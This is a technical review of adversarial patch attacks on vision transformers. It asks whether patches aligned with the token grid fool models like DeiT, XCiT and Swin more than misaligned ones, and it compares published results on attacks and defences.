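XCiT-S is the only one of the three models on which the two placements differ noticeably, with a gap of 1.8 points. Out of 1,000 images, 67 withstood the aligned patches, 49 withstood the misaligned ones, and 41 withstood both (the worst-case row). Misaligned patches succeeded on 26 images where aligned patches failed, while aligned patches succeeded on only 8 where misaligned patches failed. If the two types were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. On ResNet-50, the control,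 the corresponding numbers are 5 and 6.

So the XCiT-S result is probably not an accident of which images Croce and Hein drew. But it comes from only one trained network, and XCiT-S is an unusual transformer. Its convolutions blend neighbouring tokens, so the grid lines separate them less sharply than in DeiT. The preference for misaligned patches on XCiT-S may therefore not hold for a plain ViT.

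Testing only aligned patches can overstate robustness. XCiT-S withstood the aligned patches on 67 images, but the attack succeeded on 39% of those once the attacker could also use intersections. Part of this effect comes from giving the attacker more places to try, because the attack also succeeded on 5 of the 17 images (29%) on which ResNet-50, which has no token grid, had withstood the aligned patches.

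### Higher loss and the same accuracy

Aligned and misaligned patches both reduce the accuracy of DeiT-S to zero, but the losses they reach are different. For several example images, Croce and Hein ran APGD for 100 steps at each of the 196 aligned and 169 misaligned placements and mapped the margin loss reached at each one. Aligned patches reached much higher losses on DeiT-S, while the maps for XCiT-S and ResNet-50 showed no particular difference between the two kinds of placement.

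Aligned patches can produce a much higher average loss than misaligned ones without causing more errors. A margin loss of 1 and a margin loss of 20 both mean the model answered wrongly, and robust accuracy counts each as one error. The maps also cover every placement, while accuracy after a search depends on the most damaging placement for each image.

This largely reconciles Croce and Hein's results with those of Gu and colleagues, who fixed the position before each attack and found fooling rates of 61.5% for aligned patches and 47.9% for randomly placed ones. If those rates also held for the two sets of placements in the search, an average image would have about 120 aligned placements and about 80 misaligned ones that fool DeiT-S, and the attacker needs only one of them.

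Accuracy therefore cannot rank the placements on DeiT-S. When no image out of 1,000 survives, the true share of survivors is very probably below 0.3%, and any difference between the placements has to fit inside that range. A weaker attacker, for instance one with a smaller patch or no choice of position, would leave some images standing and might bring the difference out. The loss maps suggest that aligned patches would then do better. (Adversarially trained models also keep enough accuracy for a comparison, but there Croce and Hein found no consistent order.)

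The tie means that keeping the patch off the grid lines gives DeiT-S no protection against a fully informed attacker who can choose among the intersections. The results for this model do not support the stronger claim that an attacker should prefer the intersections.

### A corner patch on DeiT-B

Croce and Hein also repeated an earlier test in which the attacker could not choose the patch's position. In that test, from the CVPR 2022 paper *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of each image, exactly over one token. They argued that standard attacks neglect the attention weights. The gradient of the self-attention output A**v** has one part that runs through the weights and another through the values. In the ViT and DeiT models they examined, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows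 the whole gradient therefore mostly changes what the patch's token contains and does little to raise its weight.

Their remedy, Attention-Fool, adds a second loss that acts on the scores before the softmax. For a patch in token p, attention head h and layer l, it is the average score that the patch's key receives from all n queries:

$$L^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{\mathbf{q}_j \cdot \mathbf{k}_p}{\sqrt{D_h}}$$

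The attack first rescales the queries and keys so that heads with large vectors do not dominate. It then combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so it can concentrate on whichever heads are easiest to manipulate. A variant uses only the class token's query. Patch-Fool's attention term uses the weights after the softmax, where the small-gradient problem remains.

DeiT-B has 82.0% clean accuracy in these tests. The results below are for the same corner token. Lovisotto and colleagues obtained all but the last, using 250 steps on 1,000 images.

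| Attack | Robust accuracy of DeiT-B (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 36.0 |
| PGD, cross-entropy and class-token attention | 33.7 |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy | 16.8 |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy and class-token attention | 13.1 |
| APGD, margin loss (Croce and Hein) | 0 |

The attention loss strengthened the attack, but on this model momentum strengthened it far more. Momentum lowered robust accuracy by 19.2 points without the attention loss, while the attention loss lowered it by 2.3 points without momentum and 3.7 points with it. Targeting all queries instead of only the class token's query made the momentum attack slightly weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 19.3%. The attention loss had a larger effect on ViT-B, where the class-token version cut robust accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6% without momentum.

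Croce and Hein then reached 0% without an attention term. They kept the patch in the corner, so the improvement did not come from searching for a better position. The 13.1% was therefore due to the limits of the earlier attack. Croce and Hein report this re-test in a single sentence without a step count, so the margin loss, the optimiser and a longer run could each have contributed.

The re-test is strong evidence that published figures overstated robustness, but it provides little evidence about alignment, because the patch covered exactly one token throughout. Better optimisation alone lowered DeiT-B's measured robustness by 13.1 points, while adding the intersections to an already strong attack lowered XCiT-S's by 2.6.

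Position did matter for the CNN. In the supplement to *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, still aligned with the tokens. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, but DeiT-B's only from 13.1% to 11.7%. Testing with a fixed corner patch therefore makes the CNN look more robust than it is. Its sensitivity to position may also help explain why ResNet-50 did so much worse when Croce and Hein let the attacker search for a location.

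The supplement also allows a rough check of whether partial control of four tokens can match full control of one. An 8×8 patch in the corner, covering a quarter of a token, left DeiT-B with 65.3% robust accuracy. A patch centred on a grid intersection consists of four such squares. If each fooled the model independently and as often as the corner square did, about 33% robust accuracy would remain, compared with 13.1% for a patch covering a full token. The misaligned patch can therefore match the full-token patch only if its four quarters reinforce one another. An attacker can optimise them together to achieve this, but the calculation gives no reason to assume that four partly controlled tokens automatically beat one fully controlled token.

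### Larger patches at any position

Misaligned patches also matter in practice because nobody can place a printed patch to the exact pixel. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) describes a method for training one patch to work on any image and at any position. A small convolutional network turns random noise into a patch, which the training program pastes at a random position in each image. The program then adjusts the convolutional network so that the transformer under attack outputs a chosen class, and leaves the transformer unchanged.

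Shao measured the share of correctly classified images that the patch turned into the chosen class, in percent:

| Patch size in pixels | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64×64 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80×80 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

So an attacker does not need to know where the grid lines are if the patch is large enough. But tests with large patches do not show whether controlling only partial tokens is enough. Wherever it lands on a 16-pixel grid, a 48-pixel patch covers at least four whole tokens, a 64-pixel patch at least nine, and an 80-pixel patch at least sixteen. Shao's patches therefore always control whole tokens, along with some partial ones around the edge.

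Shao did not train a matching set of patches for aligned positions, so the results cannot show how much the random offset weakens the attack. Misalignment may not be the cause of the low rate at 48 pixels, because making a single patch that produces one chosen class on every image is much harder than making a patch that produces any wrong answer on one image.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) mapped the effect of patch placement on ImageNet images with more than 150 million model evaluations. In some regions, patches covering as little as 2% of the image caused confident errors. Using an image-segmentation model to choose the position raised attack success by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement, across five architectures. That gain is nearly as large as the 13.6-point difference that Gu and colleagues found between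 aligned and random patches on DeiT-S, so a comparison of alignments has to spread both sets of placements evenly over the image. Croce and Hein's sets meet this condition fairly well, although the intersections stop eight pixels further from the border. No one appears to have repeated their comparison on newer transformers.

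## Do misaligned patches fail because of the model or because of the attack?

When a misaligned patch fails to fool a transformer, the model may resist any patch in that position, or the attacker may have made a patch that doesn't suit the position. Experiments that seem to disagree about this give the attacker different amounts of freedom. In Gu and colleagues' shift test, the attacker optimises a patch for one position and cannot adjust it after it moves. In their random-area test, the attacker optimises the patch in the position where it will stay. Croce and Hein also let the attacker choose the position. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fooled DeiT-S.

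| What the attacker can do | Patch on the grid | Patch off the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing once the patch has moved | 8.43 (16-pixel shift) | 0.27 (one-pixel shift) |
| Optimise the patch at a given place | 61.5 | 47.9 |
| Optimise the patch and choose the place | 100 | 100 |

Alignment with the token grid makes a moved patch about 31 times as effective, but it makes a patch optimised in place only about 1.3 times as effective. After a search, alignment makes no difference to accuracy.

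### Moving a patch tests its pixels

The shift test doesn't prove that a patch must cover whole tokens to work, because shifted patches can fail while still covering many of them. In tests that Gu and colleagues report in their supplement, a 112-pixel patch shifted four pixels to one side still covered 42 whole tokens, and one shifted four pixels in both directions covered 36, but each fooled DeiT-S only about 5% of the time. On DeiT-Ti, the rate was 12.75% after a four-pixel sideways shift and 54% after a 16-pixel one.

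After the small shift, the patch still completely covered dozens of tokens but lost most of its effect, so a lack of fully covered tokens cannot be the main reason it failed. The shift had changed the vectors that the patch's pixels produced.

Gu and colleagues also pasted finished patches into other photographs. A 16-pixel patch fooled DeiT-S 2.1% of the time, and a 112-pixel patch 13.4%. Both rates are low, but higher than the rates after a shift of a few pixels within the original photograph.

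The attack's objective doesn't reward a patch for also working one pixel to the side, so these patches are fragile, which matters to anyone who wants to print one. But the shift test doesn't measure how well a patch would work if the attacker had optimised it for the misaligned position.

### From one random place to a search

The random-area test comes closer to answering that question. Gu and colleagues do not explicitly say that they optimised each patch in the position where it was tested, but they almost certainly did, because the success rate was 47.9%, whereas a finished patch moved by one pixel succeeds 0.27% of the time.

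The search of Croce and Hein, which left no image standing, needed only one success per image. If each random place worked with probability 0.479, independently of the others, ten tries would fool the model with probability

$$1-(1-0.479)^{10}\approx 0.9985$$

or on about 99.9% of images.

Treating the ten tries as independent overestimates how often at least one succeeds, because all ten use the same photograph and the same model. If the model classifies an image by a wide margin, a patch is likely to fail in most places on it. Nearby placements also cover many of the same pixels. At the opposite extreme, if success depended only on the photograph, ten tries would fool the same 47.9% of images as one.

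On ResNet-50, successful attacks do cluster by image. Croce and Hein ran their full-length attack at about 73 placements per image, the most promising fifth of each kind, and 12 of 1,000 images survived. If each placement had succeeded independently at the 30.6% rate that Gu and colleagues measured on their own ResNet-50, about one image in 380 billion would have survived. Differences in training between the two networks cannot explain a discrepancy this large.

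A simple model of clustering lies between the extremes. Suppose each photograph has its own success rate p, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which puts the average at 50%. The share of photographs that survive n tries is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

In this model, ten tries fool the classifier on 91% of images, and 169 tries, one for every grid intersection, fool it on 99.4%. The search also used a stronger optimiser and ranked the placements instead of picking them at random, which would help explain why it succeeded on the last few images too. The same kind of classifier can therefore have a 47.9% fooling rate at one random placement and 0% robust accuracy after a search.

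That leaves the 13.6-point difference between aligned and randomly placed patches optimised in place. If the attack gets stuck more often when a patch is off the grid, the optimiser accounts for part of this difference. The ResNet-50 control cannot rule this out, because the attack might have this difficulty only on a transformer, when the patch crosses a grid line.

Croce and Hein's loss maps count against that explanation, because aligned patches still produced higher losses than misaligned ones on DeiT-S under a stronger optimiser. At least part of the difference therefore probably comes from the model. The same calculations could give a firmer answer if the share of placements with positive loss were counted separately for aligned and misaligned patches, which would give a fooling rate for each under the stronger attack. Croce and Hein published the maps as pictures for a few images and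 did not report these shares.

### Concentrated or scattered pixels

Sparse Patch-Fool, the attack in which Fu and colleagues limit the number of altered pixels, gives some idea of what an attacker gains or loses by altering a quarter of each of four tokens instead of one whole token. The attack gives every pixel in the permitted tokens a score. At each step it alters only the k pixels with the highest scores and leaves the others as they were in the photograph. This all-or-nothing selection has no useful gradient, so the attack uses straight-through estimation, which computes the update as if the selection were smooth. The attack also updates the scores of unselected pixels, so they can enter the selection later. It learns the colours at the same time as the scores.

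k is set at 0.5% of the image, or about 251 pixels, which gives the attack nearly the same pixel budget as a 16×16 patch. The last two columns give robust accuracy in percent.

| Tokens allowed | Average pixels per token | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 2 | 125 | 6.29 | 13.66 |
| 4 | 63 | 3.61 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 31 | 1.72 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
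| 196 (all) | 1.3 | 3.57 | 0.16 |

When the attack spreads its pixels over four tokens, it places an average of 63 in each, almost the same number as a patch centred on an intersection of the token grid. DeiT-S is less than a fifth as accurate when the pixels are spread over sixteen tokens as when they are all in one.

But the attack has much more freedom with these pixels than with a patch's, since it chooses both the tokens and the pixels inside them. The token limit is also only a maximum, so an attack allowed four tokens may still put nearly all its pixels into one. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a better choice of token, and the published averages don't show how the pixels were divided.

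ResNet-50 has no tokens to fill, so its results roughly measure how much the attacker gains from extra choice and wider reach alone. Going from one token to four helped the attacker more against ResNet-50 than against DeiT-S at every pixel budget for which Fu and colleagues report both. With 151 pixels, the change lowered accuracy by 18.1 points on ResNet-50 and 11.2 on DeiT-S. With 25 pixels, it lowered accuracy by 9.1 and 3.0 points. Filling a token may itself help against a transformer, in which case spreading the pixels gives up part of that benefit in return for more reach. Spreading them still helped the attacker against DeiT-S, at least when the pixels could be changed this freely.

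The table also contains direct evidence that the attack does not always find the strongest pattern. An attack that may use all 196 tokens can still choose any pattern that fits into sixteen, so a perfect attack would never do worse with more tokens. But robust accuracy on DeiT-S rises from 1.44% with sixteen tokens to 3.57% with all 196. With only 25 pixels, the effect is larger on ResNet-50, where robust accuracy rises from 38.54% with 32 tokens to 49.20% with all of them. More than ten points of that apparent robustness come from the difficulty of the search, nearly as much as the difference between aligned and random patches on DeiT-S.

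### One patch for every position

Shao presented G-Patch in July 2023 as a way to avoid the alignment problem. He writes that the patches in earlier work on vision transformers "must be precisely aligned with the input image patches", which would make them impractical as printed objects. His evidence is the one-pixel shift test.

This is right about finished patches that someone then moves, but it was already out of date as a claim about what can fool a transformer. Gu and colleagues had reported successful attacks in random areas in the same paper, and Croce and Hein had published theirs on intersections the year before.

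Shao also contrasts vision transformers with CNNs, saying that patches work anywhere in view against CNNs. But patches for ResNets failed just as badly in the shift test. The CNN patches he means come from the method of Brown and colleagues, who optimised one patch over many locations, whereas Gu and colleagues optimised theirs for a single location. The contrast is mostly between these two training objectives, and each would have produced patches with similar tolerance to shifts on either kind of model.

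G-Patch goes back to the older objective. Its generator, the small network that makes the patch, has five convolutional layers. The last one ends in the function

$$k\tanh(x)+k,\qquad k=0.5$$

which keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. Shao trained each configuration for 40 epochs, with a random position in every image, and kept the best patch. On ViT-B/16 the success rate rose from 6.7% at 48 pixels wide to 97.1% at 80 pixels.

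He attributes the success to generating the patch instead of optimising its pixels directly. The paper doesn't test this, which would require a second run that optimised the pixels directly with the same loss and the same random positions. Its results show that one large patch can work at any offset, but not whether the generator helps.

Gu and colleagues had already tried something close to the missing run. In their supplement, they adjusted pixels directly while changing the photograph and the patch's position at every step, and parts of the target object became recognisable in the patches for both DeiT and ResNet. However, they showed the patches without reporting success rates and may have used only positions on the grid, so this experiment does not replace the comparison either.

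Shao printed his patches on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The patch's offset from the token grid is uncontrolled in a photo, and its scale and angle usually change too, so a physical test covers far more than misalignment. He shows examples in which the patch worked but doesn't report a success rate.

A student project built on G-Patch tested smaller patches, 16 and 32 pixels wide, placed either at random, over tokens or on intersections. It found that placements chosen with the token layout in mind did better than random ones. Those could be placements over tokens or on intersections, so the finding does not favour either side of the dispute. As student work, it also deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

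### Why the grid matters less as patches grow

Suppose a patch is s pixels wide and its left edge lies a pixels past a grid line. If a is zero, the patch spans ⌊s/16⌋ whole tokens from left to right, where the brackets mean rounding down. Otherwise its first 16 − a pixels only fill up a token that it entered partway through, and the number of whole tokens is

$$w(s,a)=\left\lfloor\frac{s+a}{16}\right\rfloor-1,\qquad 1\le a\le 15$$

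The worst offset is one pixel, which leaves 15 pixels of the patch before the next grid line. At that offset, the patch must be 15 + 16 = 31 pixels wide to cover one whole token. The same holds vertically, so every square patch at least 31 pixels wide contains a whole token at any position. The number of whole tokens in the square is the number that fit horizontally times the number that fit vertically.

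| Patch width in pixels | Whole tokens when aligned | Whole tokens at offset (8, 8) | Share of the patch in whole tokens at (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 48 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 64 | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 80 | 25 | 16 | 64% |

At these widths, misalignment leaves the attacker with one fewer row and one fewer column of whole tokens. A 16-pixel patch loses its only whole token, while an 80-pixel patch keeps 16 of its 25. For a patch s pixels wide, with s from 16 to 31, the share of grid offsets that leave a whole token inside the patch is ((s − 15)/16)². This share is 0.4% at 16 pixels and 19% at 22 pixels, the width of a patch that covers 1% of the image.

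A 32-pixel patch contains at least one whole 16-pixel token wherever it is placed. The attacker can alter only that token and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, so the best 32-pixel patch at any offset does at least as much damage as the best aligned 16-pixel patch inside it. A 48-pixel patch always contains at least four whole tokens, and Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-S every time when they attacked four tokens, though those four may not have been adjacent. Alignment can therefore hardly matter from about 48 pixels up, provided that the attacker optimises the patch for its image and position.

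This reasoning doesn't apply to a patch that has to work everywhere. At each of the 256 offsets, the grid divides the patch differently, so the whole tokens inside it receive different crops of its pixels. The same pattern has to work at every offset, on images the attacker has never seen. This helps explain why G-Patch reached only 6.7% at 48 pixels, even though it always controlled at least four whole tokens.

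In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to make natural-looking patches that make a classifier predict a chosen class, and placed them either in the centre of the image or at random. On ViT-B/16, 32-pixel patches succeeded 96.74% of the time in the centre and 2.66% at random. A centred patch of that size is aligned with the grid because it starts 96 pixels from the edge, exactly six tokens in. A centred 64-pixel patch is also aligned, but patches of that size succeeded less often in the centre (79.89%) than at random (87.91%). At first, these results seem to show a large grid effect that follows the pattern the geometry predicts.

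The same table gives good reasons to doubt that reading. DenseNet-121, a CNN without a token grid, also showed a large gap at 32 pixels, with a success rate of 91.51% for centred patches and 29.46% for randomly placed ones. On any model, a centred patch has the advantage of having to work in only one position, and photographs usually have their main object there. The figures also look unstable. Doubling the patch's width lowered the success rate on DenseNet-121 at both placements, although a larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to control. Two different transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, have identical results for random 32-pixel patches, which suggests a copying error. Kazoom and colleagues never varied the grid offset around one location, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

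In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested patches that imitate creased clothing. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether an image contains a person, then optimised patches under random positions, rotations of up to 20 degrees, scale changes and simulated folds. With the patch at a random position, the models missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The most resistant model was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of photographs than the usual ImageNet. An otherwise similar model pre-trained on the usual ImageNet missed 66.40%.

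These patches are too large to reveal much about alignment. They start at 128 pixels wide, about a third of the image's area, and an upright square of that width fully covers at least 49 of the 196 tokens wherever it lies. In the final tests, the patches ranged from 30% to 60% of the image's size. Even if those percentages refer to width rather than area, the smallest patch was about 67 pixels wide and covered at least nine whole tokens when upright. Cools and colleagues did not compare the patches with random noise of the same size, so some of the missed detections may be due only to the patch covering the person.

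## Is the weakness due to the token grid or to attention?

Researchers have blamed two parts of the vision transformer for its weakness to small patches. Gu and colleagues blame attention, which lets a single token fully controlled by the attacker draw most of the attention weight. Joshi, Akula and colleagues blame the grid in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*. Because the tokens do not overlap, each part of the image enters the model through a single vector, and an attacker who overwrites that vector removes the only copy of that part.

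DeiT-S is fooled less often when patches move from grid positions to random ones, but either the token grid or attention could explain this. Models with only one of the two are more useful for finding the cause. If attention is the cause, a model with the same grid but no attention should resist patches better than DeiT, and a patch's alignment with the grid should matter less. If the grid is the cause, that model should be as vulnerable as DeiT, and a transformer with overlapping tokens should be less vulnerable and less sensitive to alignment. Most of the experiments measure only overall vulnerability, so they provide only indirect evidence about alignment.

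### A grid without attention

MLP-Mixer cuts an image into squares as a ViT does, but it passes information between tokens through a small network instead of attention. The network's weights are the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change them by altering what a token contains.

Gu and colleagues trained Mixer and several other architectures and attacked each with a single patch:

| Model | How pixels enter | How information spreads | Fooling rate |
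|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Separate 16-pixel squares | Attention over the whole image | 61.5% |
| LeViT | Convolutions | Attention | Between ViTs and CNNs |
| Swin | Separate 4-pixel squares | Attention inside shifting windows | Close to CNNs |
| Mixer-Base | Separate 16-pixel squares | Fixed weights over the whole image | 31.36% |
| ResNet-50 | Overlapping filters | Convolutions | 30.6% |

Mixer's rate is less than one point above ResNet-50's and about half of DeiT-S's. This is the best evidence that a grid alone does not make a model easy to fool. It is less informative about alignment, because Gu and colleagues report no test of randomly placed patches on Mixer. An aligned patch completely controls one of Mixer's token vectors, so moving the patch out of alignment might weaken the attack on Mixer too.

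Swin has both a grid and attention but is about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single patch cannot manipulate attention that works locally and regroups the tokens from layer to layer. But a 16-pixel patch covers 16 of Swin's first-layer tokens, and a window holds 49, so a patch inside one window makes up a third of it. An attacker should be able to dominate that window quite easily. The windows do restrict the patch's reach, since no token outside the window attends to it in that layer.

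The success rates at different positions also suggest that it matters how far a patch's influence can spread. Gu and colleagues found similar rates all over the image on DeiT, but on the ResNets, patches near the centre worked best, even in photographs with the main object in a corner. They suspect that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units, whereas every DeiT token can interact with every other. But Mixer also connects the whole image and is not especially vulnerable, so the weakness seems to require both long-range connections and weights that the attacker can change through the input.

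Croce and Hein did the reverse test, adding a grid to a CNN. They gave ResNet-50 a first layer that splits the image into separate squares, and added depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. After whole-image adversarial training, this version kept 17.1% accuracy under patches, against 16.3% for a ResNet-50 retrained without these changes. The difference of eight images out of 1,000 is easily within chance. The grid therefore caused no visible loss of accuracy under patches, although its squares were much smaller than DeiT's and the added convolutions could have hidden a small effect.

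### Smoothing the attention weights

If one token can take too much weight, spreading the weights more evenly should help. Gu and colleagues divide every attention score Z_ij by a temperature T greater than one before applying the softmax:

$$A_{ij}^{\text{smooth}}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(Z_{ik}/T)},\qquad T>1$$

At T = 2, the lead of 7.5 that normally gives one token 90% of the weight shrinks to 3.75, and the token's share falls to about 18%.

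Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT and LeViT more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy, but barely helped Swin. They take this as confirmation that attention causes the weakness. They also claim that smoothing always brings an attacked token's vector closer to its clean value, which cannot be true for every input. Without an attack, the original model's vectors don't deviate from their clean values, but smoothing changes them. The claim can hold only when the attack is strong enough for the benefit of smoothing to outweigh this distortion.

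Gu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised the patches against the smoothed model. If they reused patches made for the original model, the improvement means little, because in their tests a 16-pixel patch made for one of their four main models fooled another at most 2.2% of the time.

An attacker who knows T can aim for a larger lead. In the example, a lead of 15 restores the 90% share at T = 2. Limits on pixel values and the normalization before each attention step may prevent the attacker from reaching that lead. If so, smoothing would give real protection. Testing this requires patches optimised against the smoothed model. Even a real improvement would be weak evidence about the role of alignment unless it was larger for aligned patches than for misaligned ones.

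### The token attack and the retrained Swins

Joshi and colleagues start from an attack that chooses which tokens to change. For each square b of the image, it computes

$$S(b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in b}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|^2}$$

where L is the loss and x_i are the colour values in the square. A high value means that small changes to the square would affect the loss strongly. The attack selects the K squares with the highest values and follows the gradient to change their pixels without a limit on size, for at most 100 steps.

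The test used 10,000 ImageNet images and ready-made models. With one 16-pixel square under attack, Swin kept 69.1% accuracy, ViT 59.5%, ResNet-50 38.3% and DeiT3-Small, from a later version of DeiT, 21.3%. ViT and DeiT3-Small have the same kind of grid and global attention, yet their accuracy differs by 38 points. ViT also did better than all three ResNets in the comparison. Size and training evidently matter a great deal, so comparisons of ready-made models cannot isolate the effect of the grid.

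The attack does give some information about partial control of a token. When it could change five 8-pixel squares, a distilled DeiT kept 36.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 22.9%. With five 16-pixel squares, DeiT fell to 1.0% and ResNet-50 to 4.7%. Enlarging the squares from part of a token to a whole token thus helped the attacker more against the transformer. This fits the case for aligned patches, but the token grid and attention explanations both predict it. Several of the 8-pixel squares could also lie inside the same token.

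To test their explanation, Joshi and colleagues trained four Swin models that differ in a setting called the shift. Joshi and colleagues do not state how many squares they attacked, but the results resemble those for five squares in their other tests. The accuracies below are in percent.

| Shift | No attack | 4-pixel squares | 8-pixel squares | 16-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 60.3 | 33.5 |
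| 1 | 82.0 | 73.8 | 64.0 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 74.4 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

The shift that the paper varies is a setting in Swin's shifted-window attention that controls how many tokens the attention windows move from one layer to the next. Changing it alters which tokens can attend to each other, but in all four models the input squares remain four pixels wide and do not overlap. The paper instead describes the shift as the number of pixels by which neighbouring tokens overlap, and concludes that overlap makes the model more robust.

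The experiment therefore cannot show that overlapping tokens help. If the differences are real, they come from the pattern of attention, which fits Gu and colleagues' explanation better than the one Joshi and colleagues draw from them. The trend is also less regular than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They say the first step, from 0 to 1, makes the largest difference, but under 16-pixel squares the first step adds 2.7 points, the second adds 6.3, and the third loses 4.4. Some of this variation may come from training alone, because only one model was trained for each shift.

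### Tokens that really overlap

A convolutional stem makes neighbouring tokens draw on overlapping areas of the image. It replaces the single matrix **E** with a few convolutional layers that gradually shrink the image to the size of the token grid. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses four layers for models with 16-pixel tokens. Each layer has 3×3 filters that move two positions at a time across its input. A unit in the first layer covers an area 3 pixels wide, and this width grows to 7, 15 and then 31 pixels in the later layers. Neighbouring tokens are still 16 pixels apart, so their areas overlap by 15 pixels.

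With this convolutional stem, an attacker would need a patch 31 pixels wide to control all the pixels behind a token, so a 16-pixel patch cannot do it in any position. If aligned patches are strong because they have exclusive control of a token, the stem should remove most of their advantage. A patch's position would still matter, because the filters move in fixed steps and a token's central pixels reach it by more routes than those at the edge.

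Singh and colleagues trained models with and without the stem, using whole-image adversarial training. They also tested isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the same 16-pixel grid as a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention. The four combinations separate the two explanations neatly, though Singh and colleagues did not test patches. The nearest substitute is their ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes to the image. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the limit is 75, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy under this attack was as follows:

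| | Separate squares | Convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (ViT-S) | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| Convolutions (isotropic ConvNeXt-S) | 14.9% | 27.9% |

Removing attention made almost no difference, while overlapping tokens raised accuracy by more than 11 points in both cases. The Mixer comparison had suggested the opposite. But an ℓ1 attacker can scatter changes over the whole image. The limit also allows at most 75 colour values to change by their full range, and a 16×16-pixel patch contains 768, so the attacker cannot fill a token with full-range changes. The attack may therefore not reveal the weakness that Gu and colleagues found.

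The benefit is also inconsistent across model sizes, so the gain in the small models is not a general effect of overlap. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, the stem lowered ℓ1 accuracy from 29.2% to 28.1% on the medium ViT and from 33.1% to 31.2% on the base-sized one.

Tests of hybrid models with actual patches provide only weak evidence. LeViT starts with convolutions and has an intermediate fooling rate, but it also differs from DeiT in other ways. Croce and Hein found misaligned patches slightly more effective than aligned ones on XCiT, which also starts with convolutions. Both results suggest that blending neighbouring pixels early makes the grid lines less important. A direct test would attack Singh and colleagues' four small models at grid offsets (0, 0) and (8, 8). They have published their robust models, but the test would also need normally trained versions, since adversarial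 training could change the effect of alignment.

### Shifts by whole tokens

The grid has a clearer effect on what happens when an image moves. A ViT's tokens have shift equivariance, another name for translation equivariance, only when the image moves by whole tokens. Let τ(x) be the grid of token vectors for image x before the model adds position vectors, and let S_d shift an image sideways by d pixels. Apart from what happens at the borders,

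$$\tau(S_{16n}\,x)=S'_n\,\tau(x)$$

where S'_n moves the token vectors n places along the grid.

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) attributes this limitation to cutting the image into squares, to position vectors, and to attention inside windows. Global attention preserves equivariance, because reordering the tokens only reorders the results. The sensitivity of a ViT's token vectors to small shifts therefore starts with the grid, even if attention later makes one of those vectors so influential.

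Redesigned transformers can remove this sensitivity. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023), the model chooses the position of the grid to suit each image. In one dimension, with tokens of length L, it considers all L possible offsets and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$m^*=\arg\max_{0\le m<L} F\!\left(X^{(m)}\mathbf{E}\right)$$

X^(m) is the image cut into tokens at offset m, and F is a function that does not depend on token order. When the image shifts, the best offset shifts with it, so the tokens stay the same but their order changes. The proof assumes circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other. The design also changes the attention, token merging and position vectors so that the whole network is equivariant.

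On such a model, a patch would have no fixed alignment with the grid. The attacker would have to predict where the grid lines fall, and they could move when the patch changes the image. But an attacker with full access could include F in the optimisation and look for a patch that shifts the grid to a position that helps the attack. Equivariance also applies only when the photograph and the patch move together, so an attacker who moves the patch within the same photograph may still find places where it does more harm.

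### A defence that works on whole tokens

The grid also limits defences that repair suspicious tokens. *STRAP-ViT*, a method from March 2026, looks for tokens with unusual contents after the model has computed their vectors. It turns each vector into a probability distribution *p* with a softmax and compares it with a reference *q* from clean images:

$$s=\sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)}$$

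H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and s is zero when the two distributions match. The defence then changes the highest-scoring tokens using a random combination of three operations. One limits the size of a token's vector, another shrinks and recentres it, and the third applies a softmax.

*STRAP-ViT* uses at least two, four or eight tokens, aiming to cover at least half of the patch. Whether a given number is enough depends on the patch's size and offset. The table shows the largest share of a patch that each number of 16-pixel tokens can cover.

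| Patch width | Grid offset | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | (0, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | (8, 8) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | (0, 0) | 32% | 64% | 96% |
| 40 | (4, 4) | 28% | 52% | 91% |
| 50 | (0, 0) | 20% | 41% | 82% |
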